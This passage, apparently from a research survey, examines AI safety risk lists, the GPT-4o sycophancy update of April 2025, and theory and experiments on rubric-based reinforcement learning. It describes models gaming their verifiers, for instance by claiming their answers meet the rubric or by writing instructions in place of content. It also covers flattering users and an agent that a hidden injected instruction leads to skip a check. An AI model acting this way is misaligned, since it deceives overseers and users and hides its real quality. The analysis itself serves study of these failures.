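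Lists for agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and payment systems, categorise risks differently. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, criticises earlier agent benchmarks for listing causes and consequences side by side. For example, prompt injection and unauthorised access often appear as separate risks, though the first can lead to the second. The earlier lists also cover few of the risks that come from tools, such as misleading tool descriptions.

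ATBench, from the same laboratory, therefore labels every unsafe run in three ways: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong, and what harm resulted. It lists eight sources, 14 failure modes and ten harms. In one example, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary on Discord, a messaging platform. An annotator using a flat list might have to choose between "prompt injection" and "misinformation", but ATBench lets them record both.

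This structure makes some gaps visible. The three sets of labels allow 1,120 combinations, and the benchmark has 497 unsafe runs, so at least 623 combinations have no example. Some of those make no sense, but a developer can check whether the others could happen. Going through the combinations can't reveal a source of risk beyond the eight already listed, however.

The labels are also hard to apply. GPT-5.4 detected 87% of the unsafe runs but named the right failure mode only 13.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. A human audit of the whole benchmark changed five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe runs. Annotators and models must choose exactly one label for each question. One harm category, "functional and opportunity harm", includes poor performance that the other nine don't cover, but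 sources and failure modes have no similar category for leftover cases.

Guards whose harm lists were written for chat missed most of the unsafe runs. Llama Guard 4 caught 31% of them and Qwen3Guard 0.4%, while ShieldAgent, a guard for agents, caught 81%. The lists explain only part of this gap, because both chat guards are also prompted to assess just the last message, and an agent may do the damage several steps earlier.

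### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of the three lists compared above has an entry for sycophancy, the tendency to please users through excessive flattery or agreement. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

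OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. For this update, the company changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

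Before launch, the company ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Experts talked to the model in sessions that staff call "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing version.

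The automated results for the GPT-4o update were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly include it, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

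The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Before the launch, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. The company was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's feelings or views back, but had not yet turned either into a launch test. The harm was therefore missing from the list that governed the release even though OpenAI had already thought of it.

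The episode also gives reason to doubt that list-free feedback will catch what a list misses. Thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests have no fixed categories, so users could have marked the flattery down. But many seem to have liked it, and the ratings probably made the model more flattering. The experts' impressions were the only launch check that picked up the problem. These explanations come from the company itself, which described its account of the causes as an early assessment.

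Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give feedback before a launch, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

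### Emotional reliance and delusions

About six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add two related harms, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its baseline tests for future models. Emotional reliance means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, for instance at the expense of relationships with other people. The mental health tests cover conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and check, among other things, whether the model affirms beliefs that have no basis in reality.

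GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, before these tests existed. OpenAI later ran them on the August version, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the results with those of an October update. The figures are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
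| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Eleven existing tests, range | 0.653–0.933 | 0.706–0.959 |

The August model's two lowest scores were on the harms that nobody had tested for at launch. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so these scores don't show that the model mishandled most such conversations in practice. Some of the rise by October may reflect training towards the test, because OpenAI used the same detailed descriptions of good and bad behaviour to teach the model and to measure its progress.

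Other measurements show smaller improvements. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies in real use fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These figures have different baselines and come from different conversations, but they all show improvement.

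The harms may have gone unmeasured partly because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with a few thousand people would include only a handful of these users, but with 500 million weekly users, 0.15% is 750,000 people.

The history of these additions resembles that of sycophancy, though OpenAI does not link them to a single incident. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance in the spring, and it said its August model was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. So the company had some way of measuring these problems before it added them to its standard tests. It kept both in its baseline for the next model, GPT-5.1. Outsiders still can't see exactly what the entries cover.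 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the published results give little more than category names.

### The case for a fixed list

A shared list lets people compare systems. If one company tests for defamation and another doesn't, their overall failure rates measure different things. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues could not score their classifier directly against several other guards because each used its own categories.

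A narrow list is also easier to apply accurately. Ghosh and colleagues note that an evaluator for a benchmark is easy to train because the task is precise and limited. Newer harms are harder to define. Even the clinicians who assessed OpenAI's replies on mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. If MLCommons added emotional reliance to its benchmark, differences between two chatbots' scores might partly reflect the evaluator's threshold for reliance.

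MLCommons also presents its list as a minimum. Ghosh and colleagues expect some companies to be stricter, but allow developers to leave out hazards that depend on context, such as sexual content in an application for adults. The benchmark is meant to test how chatbots respond to malicious and vulnerable users, so it would be unfair to fault it for omitting sycophancy.

However, AILuminate's own descriptions can encourage people to read more into its grades than they measure. Ghosh and colleagues call the benchmark "comprehensive" and its assessment standard "complete". When addressing how comprehensive it is, MLCommons cites the 1,000 prompts per hazard, which shows how thoroughly the benchmark tests the 12 hazards but not whether 12 is enough. Elsewhere on the same page, MLCommons says that the benchmark covers only the listed hazards and types of user, and that a good grade means a system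 is relatively safe, "not that it is risk free". To earn the top grade, a system must commit violations in fewer than 0.1% of its replies, or fewer than 12 in the official English test. A chatbot could do that while agreeing with every delusion its users brought to it, as long as its replies didn't also violate one of the 12 entries.

MLCommons plans to revise the list. Ghosh and colleagues expect to add hazards as new risks emerge, and they name bias as a candidate. Version 1.1 excluded bias because of the test format. The benchmark uses single prompts, and bias tends to show only over longer or repeated conversations.

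Every revision makes old and new scores harder to compare, so MLCommons ties each official score to a particular version. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Running the new tests on the August version of GPT-5 got around this problem by giving both versions of the model scores on the same longer list. This works only while the developer can still run the older model, and it reveals that model's failures after people have used it.

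## Why would optimisation push failures off the list?

Training for the GPT-4o update probably strengthened a fault that no launch test measured. Optimisation pressure can do this through neglect, trade or drift. Neglect happens when the policy stops putting effort into a quality that doesn't raise its score. Trade happens when the fault raises the score on a listed criterion. Drift happens when a trait has no effect on the score, so the reward doesn't keep it stable as the policy changes.

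A policy trained on the limewater rubric might leave out warnings to make room for more chemistry (neglect). If the rubric had an item for a clear conclusion, the policy might learn to claim falsely that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, because that sounds clearer than a qualified answer (trade). Its answers might also become chattier for reasons unrelated to the rubric (drift).

Trade happens among people too. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating. In language models, trade can exploit a judge's mistakes as well as a gap in the list. Rezaei and colleagues mention earlier rubric training in which policies began to praise their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which led the judge to credit the answers for relevance.

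Drift can start by accident. If the higher-scoring rollouts in a group happen to be chatty, the update makes chattiness more likely. Such accidents cancel out on average, but a run of them can still move the policy a long way. Drift can also occur when an answer becomes more likely because it resembles answers that scored well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy and show that the probability of an output depends partly on the rewards of other outputs with similar features.

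### Workers with several tasks

Economists have a theory of why human workers neglect tasks that aren't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and drill the basic skills on the test instead.

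In the model, a teacher's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate, α, times the measured result. If the school can't measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all, the best bonus rate for basic skills is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. The C terms describe how the teacher's personal cost rises with effort, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the test. The important term is C₁₂, which is positive if work on basic skills makes work on higher-order thinking harder and negative if it makes that work easier.

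Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1 and the test has no noise. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.5, because a larger bonus would draw too much effort away from higher-order thinking. If C₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, because the bonus encourages both kinds of teaching. Whether a partial measure does harm therefore depends on how the tasks interact.

Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's speed but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can move attention freely between the two, and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed then draws all the contractor's attention to speed, so a fixed wage is better. The fixed wage works only because they also assume that people will do some work, and do it as asked, without a bonus.

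A language model has something similar in the behaviour it learned before reinforcement learning. Training it less hard against the score, like offering a smaller bonus, leaves more of that behaviour intact.

### How far an unlisted quality can fall

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) replace the employer with a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. The person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only J of them. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

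The theorem assumes that each attribute has a lower limit, that the robot's score always rises when a mentioned attribute rises, that more of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource, and that the robot can exchange one attribute for another in small steps. Under these conditions, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum once the robot has finished optimising. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly, use the freed resource to increase a mentioned attribute, and raise its score.

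The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being equally. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each at 5. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

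A minimum need not be a disaster, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states above each level is compact.) Some unmentioned attribute must also be able to fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimisation can do harm in those cases too. To show that it is too weak, Neth takes two features, x and y, whose sum is the true value, and has the optimiser maximise only x. Neither feature can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, so the optimiser ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The total falls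 from 6 to about 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2, even though y drops to zero.

Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, optimising to the end leaves things worse than they were at the start. For a rubric that omits safety, the condition requires the untrained model's answers to be better than the best answers that disregard safety entirely. That may well be true for chemistry experiments, but probably not for questions about poetry.

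These results describe the end of optimisation, and developers usually stop sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have a more encouraging theorem about small steps. If the goal includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the robot lowers other attributes only to free resources for those, then a small enough increase in the score also increases true value. The person can then choose new attributes and repeat the process. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, which the person used an incomplete goal to avoid because it was too hard.

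A complete list can also fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that include every attribute but trade them off differently from the person. In its example, a restaurant's AI system has a goal that increases with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Some goals of this kind are still highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction entirely. The paper proves that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

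### A worked example

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' model to language models. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort, B, among several qualities. Effort is anything that the policy can't use on one quality if it has already used it on another, such as the words in an answer. Each extra unit of effort on a quality improves it by less than the one before.

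They assume that the policy follows the evaluator's score to some degree, λ, between 0 and 1, and otherwise follows the developer's real aims, which it has absorbed. If w is the true worth of a quality and r is its weight in the reward, the policy acts as if the quality had this effective weight:

listed quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unlisted quality: (1 − λ)w

Under their Proposition 1, an unlisted quality then gets less effort than is ideal, and true value is lower than it could be.

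Suppose relevance, clarity and safety each have a true weight of 1, but the rubric lists only relevance and clarity, each with a reward weight of 1. The effort budget is 1, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.9. The effective weights are then 1 for relevance, 1 for clarity and 0.1 for safety. With square-root returns, the policy divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which are 1, 1 and 0.01.

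| | Ideal split | Safety unlisted | Safety added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on relevance | 0.333 | 0.4975 | 0.333 |
| Effort on clarity | 0.333 | 0.4975 | 0.333 |
| Effort on safety | 0.333 | 0.005 | 0.333 |
| Score for relevance and clarity | 1.155 | 1.411 | 1.155 |
| True value | 1.732 | 1.481 | 1.732 |

Moving from the ideal split to the split the rubric encourages raises the listed score by 22% but lowers true value by 14%. A developer who saw only the score would report an improvement. Adding safety to the list with a weight of 1 restores the ideal split.

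True value recovers fully only because the new weight is exactly right. A weight of 0.5 brings true value to 1.681, which recovers most of the loss. With a weight of 3, 80% of the effort goes to safety and true value is only 1.530, little better than when safety is left off the list. This is a small-scale example of the problem Cross and colleagues describe.

Proposition 1 compares the trained policy with an ideal one, but an untrained model is rarely ideal. If the model initially allocated only 0.1 to each quality, its true value would be 0.949. Training on the incomplete list would raise that to 1.481 even though safety would collapse, so the model would be better overall but have a new weakness.

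Wang and Huang also divide each effective weight by the true weight to get a "distortion index", D, which they say developers can compute before deployment. They claim that a listed quality gets too little effort if its D is below 1, but the example contradicts this. If both reward weights fall to 0.9, relevance and clarity have a D of 0.91, yet each still gets 0.497 of the effort instead of a third. With a fixed budget, whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its D compares with the others. Unlisted qualities always have the lowest D, so the index does correctly show that they are the most exposed.

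The model describes neglect, since it assumes that more of every quality is welcome and the worst a policy can do is abandon one. Modelling trade requires an extra term. Suppose false certainty adds 0.1 to the listed score and takes 0.5 off the true value. With λ at 0.9, the policy's net gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.04, so it adopts the fault. With λ at 0.8, it would lose 0.02, so it does not. A modest increase in pressure can therefore make a fault appear suddenly, whereas neglect grows gradually.

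### When a missing criterion changes the training

The models so far describe where optimisation ends up. Rezaei and colleagues look at a single training step, as the motivation for a method that adds criteria during training. Each step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected reward fastest. They compare the gradient under the rubric with the one that a complete list would give:

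gradient error ≤ (typical size of the policy's own gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Adding an important criterion to the list therefore lowers the upper limit on the error, though the actual error can be far smaller than this limit. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter limit, which uses the standard deviation of the missing reward (how much that reward varies from answer to answer) instead of the total missing weight.

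Suppose the rubric lacks an item that deducts five points for advice to stopper the flask. If half the rollouts contain that advice, the missing item's score would have a standard deviation of 2.5 across rollouts. If one in a hundred does, the standard deviation would be about 0.5. If all or none do, it would be zero, and the item would not have changed any rollout's advantage. A gap can therefore be harmless at the start of training and begin to matter once a few rollouts show the fault.

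Shang and colleagues similarly conclude that, in a simplified setting, training on a faulty reward gives nearly the same policy as training on the true one if the starting policy almost never produces the outputs that the evaluator scores wrongly. In that setting, training's push on an output equals the output's probability times its advantage, plus the effect of similar outputs. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000 appears in about 0.2% of groups, compared with 56% for one that occurs in one answer in 20.

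This guarantee weakens as training gets longer, because the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially. It also assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a real language model. Still, it suggests that developers should look first for unlisted faults that the untrained model already shows occasionally.

Some errors in the reward even help the policy learn. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers if they are common and earn a moderate reward, and that scoring such answers low can speed up learning. So if the untrained policy succeeds partly far more often than fully, it may be better to leave an item that gives credit for partial success off the list.

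According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of selecting harder for high scores depends on how common extreme gaps between the score and the true goal are, compared with extreme values of the goal itself. As extreme gaps become more common, harder selection stops helping and then does harm. An answer that meets every criterion but would burst a flask has such a gap, so selecting answers with a list that omits rare but severe faults is especially risky.

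### When listed and unlisted qualities improve together

The worked example assumes that the budget is fixed, that the qualities don't affect one another, and that the policy has learned little of the developer's wider aim. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result.

A larger budget can hide the neglect of safety. If training also makes the policy more capable, raising its budget from 1 to 1.37, true value returns to about 1.73, but the safety score is 0.083 instead of 0.577. Overall ratings would look fine, and only somebody who checked safety would notice the loss.

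Overlap between qualities helps more. Suppose that half of any effort put into relevance also counts towards safety, perhaps because a relevant answer about gases has to discuss pressure. The policy then puts no effort directly into safety, but safety still reaches 0.517. True value is 1.930 out of a possible 1.978, a loss of only 2%. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens their result, but maintain that some loss remains unless the overlap is perfect. This case corresponds to a negative C₁₂ in the teacher's formula, where rewarding one kind of teaching also encourages the other.

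A policy that has absorbed the developer's aims has less need of a complete list. With λ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, safety gets 11% of the effort without being on the list, and true value is 1.667. Adding safety to the list then gains only 0.065, compared with 0.251 before. Wang and Huang call the two remedies complements, but these figures and the sign of their own formula make them partial substitutes. λ can't be looked up for a real model, but Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how the model behaves with and without evaluation.

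Experiments show that training on one kind of task often leaves other abilities intact. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning aimed at building applications, a model's scores held up, and in several cases rose, on tests of code editing, multilingual instructions, long documents, factual knowledge and competition mathematics. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did.

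In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared many models before and after reinforcement learning and also trained some on single subjects. The gains carried over inconsistently and could vanish on subjects that need a different pattern of reasoning. However, a gain that fails to carry over is not a loss. Together, these studies count against the idea that every unrewarded quality soon falls to its minimum.

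They provide less evidence about unlisted faults because they measure abilities that already have benchmarks. A model can keep its mathematics score while its answers become padded or overconfident. Abilities such as mathematics and coding also draw on shared skills, the same kind of overlap that protects safety in the example above. Brevity and candour may overlap less with a typical rubric item.

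Optimisation can also improve some items on a list more than others. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts with about seven yes/no criteria each. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. On a separate test of instruction following, eight of nine instruction types did no worse than before. The pattern fits Wang and Huang's remark that formatting is easier to improve than factual accuracy. A policy may therefore improve little on a listed quality if it can earn the same points more easily from another.

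### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about agents in their Proposition 2. They argue that the share of qualities an agent's evaluator covers falls towards zero as the agent gains tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent correctly passes search results to a payment system. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

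If every pair of tools interacts and the developer has the budget for three criteria per tool, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities, and the list covers 30 of them, or 55%. With 100 tools, it covers 300 of 5,050, or 6%. The proof requires that each quality take a minimum amount of resources to evaluate, and that the evaluation budget grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang consider such slow budget growth normal, because connecting a new tool takes about the same resources each time, while testing it with every existing tool takes more each time.

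The assumption about pairs may be wrong, because it requires a constant share of all pairs to interact, however many tools there are. A calendar may never exchange data with a chemistry simulator, for example. If each tool interacts with only five others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and three criteria per tool would always cover 86% of them.

The minimum cost per quality is also doubtful, because one broad criterion can cover many interactions. For example, "The agent does not send private data to anyone the user has not approved" applies to every pair of tools that could leak data. A judge may apply such a criterion badly, but that would be verifier error.

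Wang and Huang anticipate the related objection that a judge could grade the whole run. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so nearly everything else goes uncontrolled. This reply fails because a rubric also ends in a single number, and optimising a single score would produce the ideal split if that score reflected every quality in the right proportion. How much goes uncontrolled depends on which qualities affect the score. A judge without a list may overlook many of them, but the number of scores it gives doesn't determine how many.

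Even if coverage falls towards zero, the harm doesn't necessarily keep growing. Wang and Huang say that it does and cite Proposition 1, but the proposition contains no such result. The table extends the worked example, with square-root returns and λ still at 0.9, to show what is missing from their argument. Its last two columns give true value as a share of the best possible.

| Tools | Qualities covered | Each item has a reward weight of 1 | Total reward weight equals the number of qualities |
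|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 80% | 77% |
| 100 | 6% | 59% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 83% | 9% |

If each item keeps the same weight, the harm grows and then shrinks as the task grows. The listed items get 86% of the effort with 100 tools but only 38% with 1,000, because they are then such a small part of the whole. The policy divides the rest according to the aims it has absorbed. If the total reward grows with the number of qualities, all of it depends on a few items and the harm keeps growing, as Wang and Huang claim. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a short list's influence doesn't automatically weaken as the task grows, and the last column is probably the better guide.

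The proposition can be tested without settling any of this. Wang and Huang predict that the same base model, given more tools, will do worse on qualities that the evaluator doesn't score. They suggest varying the number of tools and measuring some of those qualities, but their paper reports no such experiment.

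## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed rubric?

The theory predicts that a policy will neglect qualities its list omits. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a detailed test of this prediction on real language models in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics.

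In each subject, one copy of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its verifier and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but took no part in training. The panel graded with the training rubric to expose the verifier's errors, and without it to expose failures the rubric left out.

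### Verifier error during training

On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects. To follow the errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts per subject. They looked only at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit:

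exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the verifier newly credits an answer to the limewater question for naming calcium carbonate (4 points) and for recommending eye protection (2 points). If all three panel judges find no mention of eye protection, the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%.

| Exploitation rate | Medicine | Science |
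|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training score kept climbing while the answers stopped improving. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a benchmark whose rubrics were written by physicians, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell back to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

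The exploitation rate can rise even if wrong credits don't become more common. As a policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, it earns fewer correct new credits, so wrong ones make up a larger share of new credits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new. In the Scale AI experiment, the falling panel and HealthBench scores are better evidence than the exploitation rate that training against the weak verifier was making the policy worse.

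The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, may also be better than the table suggests. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, it matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did (80.2 on a version of the F1 score, compared with their 79.7 to 80.9). Some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, but the answers came from older GPT-4 models, which had not trained against GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

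The errors were of three kinds. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave credit when the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim, such as "a white solid" for calcium carbonate. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind hardly changed between verifiers, between subjects or during training.

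A larger policy did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored both higher than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can exploit a verifier by praising its own answer, a behavior Rezaei and colleagues mention from earlier rubric training. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a Qwen2.5 model to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubrics, then used reinforcement learning on science rubrics. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for claiming to be correct or to meet the requirements.

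The judge gave these runs an average score of 0.830. When the researchers told the same judge to ignore claims about the answer itself and quote the text that supported each verdict, the average fell to 0.404. For a prompt that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one policy wrote that its answer contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The answer received full marks, while another policy's answer, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648.

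In a separate run, the policy learned to write instructions for an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance but did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points.

These are verifier errors, because the answers lacked content that the criteria required. They also depend on how training begins. Wang and colleagues trained another policy that had started by writing its own answers while the larger model guided each word. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and stricter grading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The larger model was instructed to maximise the rubric score, so the imitation stage may have taught the first policy to make such claims. Reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the habit.

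Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, report that their model also quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without improving its answers. They collected answers with unusually high scores, identified recurring tricks, and wrote an extra rubric to penalise them. With this rubric, they could train for longer without sudden jumps in the score. This kind of defence adds an exploit to the list of failures only after the model has used it.

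### When to stop training

Grading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

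The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what it would do if it could read the rubric. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's. In the runs with the weak verifier, the training score was still rising when the panel's score had begun to fall, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

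This signal can help with verifier error but probably not with a list gap, because it compares the policy with a copy of itself that is following the rubric, and the rubric has the same omissions for both. A policy could match that copy completely and still tell readers to stopper the flask.

### The same answers with and without the rubric

A better verifier keeps the training score accurate for the items on the rubric. To test whether the answers were also better overall, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it graded without them.

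The two verdicts often conflicted on the same prompt. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The list-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The averages are below, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
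| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The three judges come from different companies, and each preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so a quirk of one judge can't explain the result.

However, the judges' instructions may explain part of their preference for the original. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with 5 for one or two wrong claims and 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long can score lower even if its error rate per sentence is the same. The instructions also say that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the weakness that rubric training was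 likely to produce. Judges without that instruction might have preferred the original less often.

The strong verifier limited the damage. By GPT-5.4's ratings alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of the list-free comparisons.

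### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these rubrics mostly list things to include and rarely things to avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of a fault, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

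| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Uses a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
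| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
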